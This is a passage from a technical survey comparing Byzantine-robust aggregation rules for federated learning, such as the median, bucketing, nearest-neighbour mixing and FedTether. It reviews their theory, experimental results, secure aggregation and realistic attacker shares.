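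Momentum doesn't remove differences between clients' data. Allouah and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between the honest clients' momentum vectors and their mean is, in expectation, at most

$$3\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\Big(1+\frac{1}{n-f}\Big)\sigma^2 + 3G^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the sampling variance of one client's gradient. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Their convergence bound for training with momentum still has a floor, $36\kappa G^2$.

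Momentum, like larger batches, can even increase the plain median's bias. In the earlier example with 51 clients at +1 and 50 at −1, momentum with $\beta=0.9$ cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 0.23. The median rule then settles around 0.47 instead of 0.014, while the correct value is 0.01.

In their paper on heterogeneous data, Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum on digits sorted by class, with five attackers among 25 clients. Momentum alone was not enough against two attacks that exploit the variation among honest clients, but it worked better with bucketing, their method for making the vectors more alike.

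### Bucketing

In each round, the server randomly divides the $n$ vectors into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the roughly $n/s$ averages. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that averaging divides the expected squared distance between honest vectors by $s$. The share of false vectors can grow by the same factor, because one false vector corrupts the average of its whole bucket.

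In the earlier example of 20 honest clients, 11 send 0 and nine send 1, so the plain median is 0 and the mean is 0.45. If the clients are shuffled into buckets of two, each bucket's average is 0, 0.5 or 1. The median of the ten averages is 0.5 in 98.5% of shuffles and 0.25 in the rest, so bucketing usually reduces the median's distance from the mean from 0.45 to 0.05.

The formal guarantee requires buckets of nearly $n/(2f)$ clients, the largest size at which attackers can't spoil half of the buckets. The expected squared error of the median is then of order $f/n$ times the spread of the honest vectors, which is the best possible order. The improvement in the guarantee comes from knowing $f$, which determines the bucket size. With two attackers among 100 clients, the server could use buckets of 20 and take the median of five averages. With no attackers, all clients would share a single bucket,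 and the result would be the mean.

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiments with buckets of two. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. In the attacked runs, five of 25 clients copied one honest client.

| Setting | Mean | Plain median | Median with buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, random split | 98.8 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| No attack, split by class | 98.7 | 80.4 | 95.6 |
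| Copying attack, random split | 93.2 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| Copying attack, split by class | 92.7 | 64.3 | 78.6 |

Without attackers, bucketing recovered about 15 of the 18 percentage points lost on the class split. But the class sizes were so unequal that a model that recognised only the four most common digits would score about 94%, and one that recognised the five most common about 97%. The median with buckets may therefore still have missed several rare digits. Under the copying attack, where all digits were equally common, bucketing recovered only half the loss.

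Bucketing improved other rules enough for them to overtake the median. The geometric median reached 97.3% accuracy on the class split without attackers and 91.2% under the copying attack. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centered clipping in practice, or the geometric median with bucketing and momentum if a suitable clipping radius is hard to find.

Bucketing also lowers the number of attackers that the median can withstand. With 20 clients, the plain median withstands nine attackers, but buckets of two leave only ten averages, which lowers the limit to four. Five attackers would land in five different buckets in about 52% of rounds and could then move the median as far as they liked. The same limit appeared in the MNIST experiments with 20 clients in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, where several robust rules, including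 the median, withstood at least six attackers on their own but failed with more than four when combined with bucketing.

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing makes the vectors more alike only on average over the shuffles. Any given grouping doesn't help at all when the honest vectors within each bucket happen to be identical. Attackers can do the most damage in rounds with unlucky groupings. On CIFAR-10, with two attackers among 17 clients, the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean was larger and less stable with bucketing than with Allouah and colleagues' own method.

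How much this matters depends on the bucket size. Attackers can't choose the grouping, and an occasional round in which bucketing doesn't help is tolerable if the false values remain a minority. But if the bucket size was chosen for too few attackers, they may spoil half the buckets in some round, and one such round can ruin the model.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Nearest-neighbour mixing, the method of Allouah and colleagues, avoids the shuffle. The server measures the distance between every pair of vectors, replaces each vector with the average of the $n-\hat f$ vectors closest to it, including itself, and then takes the median of these $n$ averages.

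Suppose the server has 20 clients and correctly assumes two attackers. The 18 nearest neighbours of an honest vector can differ from the 18 honest vectors in at most two members. A false vector can enter the average only by being at least as close as an honest vector that it displaces, so its influence is limited. Averaging this argument over all honest clients shows that mixing reduces their variance, plus the squared shift in their mean, to at most $8f/(n-f)$ times the original variance. Applying a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$ to the mixed vectors then gives a new coefficient

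$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

For a fixed $\kappa$, this bound is proportional to the share of attackers when that share is small, so mixing gives the median the best possible order. Because of the constant, however, mixing does not improve the bound with two attackers among 20 clients, where the published coefficient for the median is 5.1 and the bound after mixing is 5.4. With two among 100, the bound falls from 4.2 to 0.84.

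With the median's exact worst case of 1 instead, the bound after mixing is 1.8 for 20 clients and 0.33 for 100. A plain trimmed mean with the correct tolerance has a worst case of 0.02 with two attackers among 100 clients, and it needs the same estimate of $f$ as mixing does. The worst-case theory therefore gives no reason to prefer a mixed median to a trimmed mean.

Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, with digits split very unevenly among clients ($\alpha=0.1$) and client momentum of 0.9. The table gives the highest test accuracy (%) reached during 800 rounds, averaged over five runs. Averaging without attackers reached 98.0%.

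| Attack | Plain median | With bucketing | With mixing | Plain trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift within the honest spread | 68.7 | 55.9 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Honest average, reversed and rescaled | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 | 70.0 |
| Flipped labels | 33.3 | 70.2 | 93.4 | 36.9 |
| Reversed signs | 28.0 | 51.0 | 85.1 | 27.5 |
| Copies of one honest client | 64.0 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 89.8 |

Mixing raised the median's accuracy under every attack, more than bucketing did. Bucketing made the median less accurate against the small shift, probably because buckets of two left nine averages and the attackers could spoil four. Mixing had a similar effect on the trimmed mean, raising its lowest accuracy over the five attacks from 27% to 79%.

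Reporting the best accuracy during training makes unstable runs look better than they would in practice, since a server without a test set couldn't tell when accuracy peaked. The experiment also didn't test plain averaging under attack, so it doesn't show whether the mean would have beaten the mixed median against flipped labels or copies, as it did against similar attacks in other experiments. But the differences between the median's three versions are mostly far larger than the variation between runs.

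The next table suggests why mixing helps more than its worst-case bound implies. It compares rules on two groups of 20 honest clients. In the first, 11 clients send 0 and nine send 1. In the second, two clients hold each of ten digits, and each digit has one parameter. Every client sends 1 for its own digit and 0 for the other nine, so the mean is 0.10 in every coordinate.

| Rule | First group (mean 0.45) | Second group (mean 0.10) | Attackers withstood |
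|---|---|---|---|
| Plain median | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Median with noise, $b=1$ | 0.45 on average | 0.09 on average | 9 |
| Median with buckets of two | usually 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Median with mixing, $\hat f=2$ | 0.39 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, $\hat f=2$ | 0.44 | 0 | 2 |

The trimmed mean is slightly more accurate than mixing in the first group, but in the second it drops exactly the two clients that hold each digit. Buckets of two don't help there, since at most two of the ten buckets contain a given digit. Mixing compares whole vectors, and all clients with different digits are equally far apart. If the server breaks ties at random, most neighbourhoods therefore include both clients that hold a given digit, and most of the averages contain their information. Added noise does well on average in both groups, but each round's result has a random error of about 0.3.

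On CIFAR-10, with two attackers among 17 clients, the small-shift attack kept the median with bucketing at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, even when clients' data were fairly similar. Mixing did much better. Under the label-flipping attack, both methods learned, but mixing learned faster.

The paper on truncated-quadratic loss proves that mixing helps when $f/n$ is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, a threshold that never exceeds one ninth. The proof doesn't rule out an improvement above that threshold. In the same paper's MNIST tests, rules with mixing stayed accurate with nine attackers among 20 clients when half of the data were sorted by digit. With 30% attackers, they failed once more than 80% of the data were sorted. Neighbourhoods more easily include false vectors when the honest ones are far apart.

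### When the estimate of attackers is wrong

Mixing requires an estimate $\hat f$ of $f$, and bucketing requires a bucket size suited to $f$. Unlike the plain median, both lose their protection if the server underestimates $f$.

Suppose the server mixes the vectors of 20 clients with $\hat f=2$, but three clients are Byzantine. Each average includes 18 vectors and only 17 are honest, so every average includes at least one Byzantine vector, however far it is from the others. If the honest clients send values near 0 and the attackers all send 1,800, every honest client's average becomes about 100, and so does the median. The plain median would have stayed within the honest range.

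Bucketing fails less consistently. With 100 clients and buckets of 20, a size chosen to withstand two attackers, three attackers would land in three different buckets in about half of all rounds and so control the median of the five averages. A fixed bucket size of two is safer, and Karimireddy and colleagues found it good enough in their experiments, but it still requires that fewer than a quarter of the clients be Byzantine.

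Without an estimate of $f$, a server could set $\hat f$ as high as possible, which is 9 for 20 clients. Mixing then withstands as many attackers as the plain median. In the first group in the table above, mixing does not help, because it averages each client that sends 0 only with the ten others that do. In the second group, it still returns about 0.09 per digit, close to the mean. So mixing may be worthwhile even without a good estimate of $f$, though the theory does not guarantee an improvement at that setting.

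Mixing also takes much more computation than the median alone, because it compares every pair of clients, as Krum does. Bucketing adds almost none, since averaging is fast and leaves fewer vectors to sort.

### The median as a reference point

Two methods from 2026 use the median to find suspicious clients and then average the remaining clients' vectors. When the false vectors are clearly different from the honest ones, the server can recover the full statistical efficiency of the mean.

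The truncated-quadratic rule starts from a guess and updates it several times, each time moving it towards the average of the vectors within a threshold distance of the current guess. The ideal threshold depends on $f$ and on the mean and variance of the honest vectors, which the server doesn't know. The server instead uses the coordinate-wise median for the mean and, for the spread, the median distance of the clients' values from that median in each coordinate. With the values 1, 2, 4, 7 and 100 from the first section and $\hat f=1$, starting at the median gives a threshold of 6. The rule drops the 100 and converges to the honest mean, 3.5, whereas the plain median is 4.

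*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* tested this rule on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them Byzantine, and client momentum of 0.99. The table shows the lowest accuracy (%) across six attacks.

| Share of data sorted by digit | Plain median | Truncated-quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.8 | 93.4 |
| 60% | 52.8 | 92.5 |
| 70% | 9.2 | 92.1 |

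The median's lowest scores all come from an attack that sends the honest average with its direction reversed. The experiment enlarged these false vectors to make them longer than honest ones, which favors a rule that discards distant vectors. When 70% of the data were sorted, the new rule beat the median by at most two points against copying and small-shift attacks. The new rule also needs an estimate of $f$, and training can diverge if that estimate is too low.

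Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, removes the need for that estimate. In each round the server performs these steps:

1. It computes the coordinate-wise median of the clients' updates and each client's squared distance $e_i$ from it.
2. It turns each distance into a score, $z_i = (e_i - \text{median}(e))/s$. The scale $s$ measures how much the distances typically vary, and is never less than half of $\text{median}(e)$.
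3. It gives full weight to every client with a score of up to 3, and multiplies the weight of the others by $e^{-2(z_i-3)}$.
4. It averages the updates with these weights, also counting how much data each client has.

For the five values 1, 2, 4, 7 and 100, the squared distances from the median are 9, 4, 0, 9 and 9,216. Only the value 100 scores above 3, and its weight is practically zero, so FedTether also returns 3.5 if all clients have the same amount of data. If no client scores above 3, FedTether is identical to ordinary averaging.

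The main tests used CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent after 25 rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Mean | Plain median | Geometric median | FedTether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 68.1 | 49.2 | 60.9 | 68.5 |
| Reversed updates | 55.1 | 46.9 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| Large random noise | 9.4 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 72.4 |

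The plain median beat averaging only against large random noise. Under the small shift it scored 19 points lower than the mean, and with a fourth attacker it fell to 31.8%, compared with 56.6% for FedTether. The median also trailed on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where it reached 23.4% and both the mean and FedTether reached about 35%. In a larger test with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious and 20 taking part per round, the median reached 44.4%, FedTether 60.1% and the mean 61.2%.

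FedTether's scores under the small shift are almost the same as the mean's, which suggests that it was mostly averaging. It avoided the extra damage that the median does, but did little to resist the attack itself. The attack was also weak, since each malicious client acted alone, without seeing the others' updates or adapting to the defence. Al-Masri argues that an attacker who keeps its score below 3 can do only limited harm, but leaves to future work the case where attackers collude to shift the median itself. Al-Masri also gives no convergence proof.

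The trimmed-mean baseline looks misconfigured. It reached only 9.6% under large random noise, but when three of ten clients are malicious, a trimmed mean that drops three values at each end can't leave the range of the honest values. The baseline probably dropped fewer than three at each end, so its result is weak evidence about the trimmed mean in general.

FedTether can also penalise honest clients. A client is certain to keep its full weight only if its squared distance from the median is at most 2.5 times the middle squared distance, which means its distance is at most about 1.6 times the typical one. If 11 honest clients send 0 and nine send 1, the median and the middle squared distance are both 0. The nine clients then get enormous scores and lose all their weight, so FedTether returns 0, as the plain median does. FedTether closely matched averaging in the tests, which suggests that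 such splits were rare there, but the tests didn't include the class-by-class splits on which the median does worst.

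## Applied data and deployed systems

On benchmark splits without attackers, the median usually lost accuracy. Results on data from real uses are more mixed. In one medical application, the median often beat averaging even without attackers, because some clients held poor images.

### Kidney-stone images

In *FedAgain*, Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise types of kidney stone from photographs of stones outside the body. The photographs come from three collections, one of them taken with an endoscope. The researchers made seven datasets from these collections and divided each among ten simulated hospitals. Three of the ten hospitals trained on images with added noise, blur, fog or other defects, while the test images had no added defects.

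The table gives accuracy in per cent after ten rounds, averaged over the seven datasets, with the spread. FedAgain, the paper's own rule, gives less weight to clients whose data fit the shared model badly or whose updates move it far.

| Division of the images | Mean | Median | FedAgain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 76.4 ± 9.8 | 79.3 ± 9.4 | 78.7 ± 8.1 |
| Two main stone types per client | 75.3 ± 10.2 | 74.0 ± 13.3 | 75.0 ± 7.3 |
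| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.5$ | 68.5 ± 14.8 | 72.9 ± 10.0 | 71.8 ± 11.1 |

A hospital with blurred images counts as honest because it follows the protocol, but its update shifts the model towards blurred images, while the test uses sharp ones. The mean of all honest updates is therefore not the right target, and a rule that departs from it can do better. When the images were clean and evenly divided, all the rules performed about equally well, which suggests that the median did better in the other tests because of the degraded clients.

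The Dirichlet split may add a second reason. It divides each stone type among the clients at random, so clients also differ in how many images they hold. By a rough calculation, the three degraded clients could hold between 15% and 45% of the images. Averaging weights clients by their number of images, while the median counts each client once.

The spreads mix seven datasets of very different difficulty, so they don't show whether a gap of a few points would recur. The middle row, the only one in which averaging beats the median, is also doubtful. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues give the same two accuracies, 73.98% for the median and 75.31% for the mean, for an experiment with evenly divided images and one degraded client in ten. At least one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. The median also doesn't need to know the number of Byzantine clients, although they list this requirement as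 one of its drawbacks.

### Aircraft engines

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* uses records from a NASA engine simulator, not from aircraft in service. A small network predicts how many more operating cycles an engine will last. In the main experiment, four operators hold 50 engines each. Two see one kind of fault, and the other two see that fault and a second one. The table gives the root-mean-square error in cycles, averaged over five runs. With four clients, the trimmed mean is the same as the median.

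| Attack | Mean, 4 clients | Median, 4 clients | Mean, 6 clients | Trimmed mean, 6 clients | Median, 6 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
| One client flips its fault labels | 28.7 | 21.7 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| One client reverses and doubles its update | 73.6 | 25.3 | 36.4 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| One client reverses its update and enlarges it tenfold | 84.0 | 25.8 | 84.0 | 19.5 | 18.6 |
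| Two clients do the same | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 37.3 |

Without attackers, the median barely reduces performance here. In theory, the worst-case loss is also smaller in small groups, because the median's no-attack error $\varepsilon$ is at most one third with four clients but can be almost 1 in a large federation.

With one attacker among four clients, the median prevents a collapse, but errors under the three attacks in the table are still 22 to 26 cycles. Operators who trained alone on their own 50 engines had an average error of 17.9 cycles, so the honest operators would have done better without the federation. With six clients, the median's error under the same attacks falls to between 17.6 and 18.7 cycles.

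When two of four clients are attackers, there is no honest majority and the median fails completely. With two attackers among six clients, the median partly recovers while the trimmed mean collapses, because the trimmed mean dropped only one value at each end. Dropping two would have made it the median.

The main argument for the median, that the server needn't estimate $f$, is weaker when there are few clients. With three or four clients, the only possible tolerances are zero and one, so a server that does any coordinate-wise trimming is already computing the median. Overestimating $f$ also matters less. The remaining risk is that a second client turns hostile.

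Krum kept its average error to 24.0 with two attackers among four clients, although it has no guarantee in that case. This happened because each attacker enlarged its own update, so the two false vectors were probably far apart. Two identical false vectors would have received the best possible score from Krum.

The study also tested a backdoor, an attack that makes the model fail only on inputs with a chosen mark. One client altered 30% of its training records to pair an unusual temperature reading with the label "healthy". With four clients and plain averaging, the model missed 94.9% of imminent failures that carried this reading. The median lowered the figure to 49.8% and Krum to 6.4%. On harder data with six operating conditions, the model still missed 92.6% with the median. The attack hardly changed the error on ordinary records in the main experiment, so an operator who checked only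 that error wouldn't have noticed the attack.

All these figures come from the best round of each run, which the researchers chose using the test data. A real operator couldn't choose a round this way, so its results would probably be somewhat worse.

### Software support and production use

Open-source frameworks already implement the median, so operators don't have to write it themselves. Flower, developed by Flower Labs, provides a strategy called FedMedian that implements the rule of Yin and colleagues. FedMedian is a variant of Flower's averaging strategy, so the rest of the training program can stay much the same. OpenFL offers both the median and the geometric median.

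In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) write that averaging was the only aggregation rule used in deployed applications. Their examples include Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) more recently surveyed 14 platforms and found averaging on all of them but a robust rule on only three. It names Krum and Bulyan as the robust rules but leaves out Flower's median, so it may have missed others. A platform's list of features doesn't show what its users run. FLIP, a platform from the London AI Centre, also builds its Flower strategy on averaging.

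None of these sources names an operator that uses the median in production. Some may still use it, since companies don't have to publish their aggregation rules.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the gap between research and practice partly to the computation required. A production server may combine up to 5,000 updates per round, and they consider rules that sort or compare that many updates too computationally demanding. This objection is stronger against Krum than against the median, which a server can compute without a full sort. Memory could still be a problem, since the 4 gigabytes needed for 100 clients in the earlier example would grow to 200 gigabytes for 5,000.

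### Secure aggregation

A client's update can reveal information about its data, so secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each update the server receives looks random, but the random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server can still compute the average.

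A server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates can't compute their median, because different sets of values can have the same sum but different medians. For example, 1, 2 and 10 have the same sum as 4, 4 and 5, but the first set has a median of 2 and the second has a median of 4. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes more generally that robust rules typically assume access to raw or lightly processed updates.

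Chen, Zhao and colleagues note that more than half of the industrial platforms in their survey lack secure aggregation, which would allow those servers to use a median. But three of these five platforms list encryption or multi-party computation instead, which can also hide updates.

Bucketing is a partial solution in which each bucket of clients runs its own secure aggregation and the server takes the median of the bucket averages. Larger buckets hide each client better, but the server withstands fewer attackers. With 100 clients in buckets of ten, it withstands only four. The server can't avoid this tradeoff by taking a median inside each bucket, because the median of the bucket medians can differ from the median of all clients. For example, the groups (1, 9, 9), (1, 9, 9) and (1, 1, 1) have medians 9, 9 and 1, whose median is 9, but the median of all nine numbers is 1. P2PFL, a smaller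 library that also includes the median, accordingly marks it as unsuitable for partial aggregation.

*Giskard* (2026) finds an approximate median by counting, without showing anyone a client's value. For each parameter, the search works as follows:

1. All clients receive a trial value $p$.
2. Each client answers 1 if its own value is at most $p$ and 0 otherwise. It splits the answer into secret shares and sends them to a small committee.
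3. The protocol checks that each hidden answer is 0 or 1, adds the answers and reveals the total with some random noise.
4. If the total is less than half the number of clients, the next trial value is higher. Otherwise it is lower.

Each step halves the remaining range, so 20 steps narrow it to about a millionth of its original width. A Byzantine client can change each count by at most one, however extreme its value, so Byzantine clients can still shift the median by only a limited number of ranks. The noise adds further error. Twenty answers for each of ten million parameters come to 25 megabytes before secret sharing, compared with 40 megabytes for an ordinary update. But clients have to stay connected through all 20 steps, which is hard for phones.

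*When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly private median calculation lets an eavesdropper learn who holds the median and whether each other participant lies above or below it. The modified rules can be harder to protect than the median. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes nearest-neighbour mixing as hard to combine with strong privacy guarantees, partly because the protocol must find each client's neighbours without revealing the updates.

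Clients can also protect their data by adding noise to their updates. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that this may make honest updates about rare kinds of network attack look more like hostile ones, so that the median suppresses them. Chen, Chen and colleagues proved in 2019 that symmetric noise brings the median closer to the mean on average, so the noise could instead reduce this suppression.

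### How many attackers to expect

Many experiments assume that 20% or more of the clients are Byzantine. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic for phone applications, since a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million devices. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or break into other people's, evade malware detection and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that, realistically, at most 0.1% of clients have poisoned data and at most 0.01% send manipulated updates. They base these limits on earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not on counts of real attacks.

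If the limits are right, the median guards against far more attackers than a round usually contains. With 50 clients per round and 0.1% of all clients poisoned, about 95% of rounds contain no attacker, but the median is designed to tolerate 24 in every round. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed, the median reached 84.2% accuracy, while averaging and norm bounding both reached 86.6%. Norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a set threshold and then averages, generally lost less than one percentage point to attacks by up to 1% of clients.

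Shejwalkar and colleagues go further and call plain averaging highly robust in practice, but their measure of accuracy favours that conclusion. They report the highest accuracy reached in any round, which may predate the first manipulated update, and a single such update can be large enough to ruin an averaged model. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and 50 clients take part in each round, an attacker is present in about one round in 200, so the chance of at least one manipulated update in 1,000 rounds is about 99%. The evidence for norm bounding is more convincing.

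The estimate also assumes that the operator can keep out fake clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) challenges this assumption. It puts the cost of a fake client at $1 and that of a compromised device at $100. In a system with 3,400 honest clients and norm bounding, a 5% share of fake clients (179, for $179) lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and a 30% share (1,458, for $1,458) lowered it by 17 points. A 5% share of compromised devices lowered accuracy by 3.0 points but would cost $17,000.

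Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks first. The realistic share of fake clients therefore depends largely on how well the operator can verify that each client is a real device. If 30% of clients were fake, the median wouldn't be safe either, because with 50 clients per round, attackers would make up at least half of them in about one round in 400.

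Later research has used the 2021 limits, for example to set up the attacks in *BadSampler* (2024). Chen, Zhao and colleagues also argue for assuming small shares of hostile clients, and add that many papers assume a fixed number of attackers in every round. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, about 70 of the 100 would have to be hostile for a round to have a 99% chance of including at least four. In their more realistic tests, several attacks reported as strong became weak or unstable. Those tests used averaging, so they don't show whether the median would have helped.

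The percentage of compromised clients among phones is a poor guide to small federations, where one compromised hospital among four is already 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues think such attacks are unlikely because the members have contracts with each other and professionally maintained systems. The aircraft-engine study instead considers competing suppliers, each with a reason to sabotage the shared model.

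Many networked sensors and other small devices have outdated software, and an attacker can often reach them physically, as Dang and colleagues point out. Some send their updates through a shared gateway, so an attacker who takes over that gateway could corrupt the updates of many clients.
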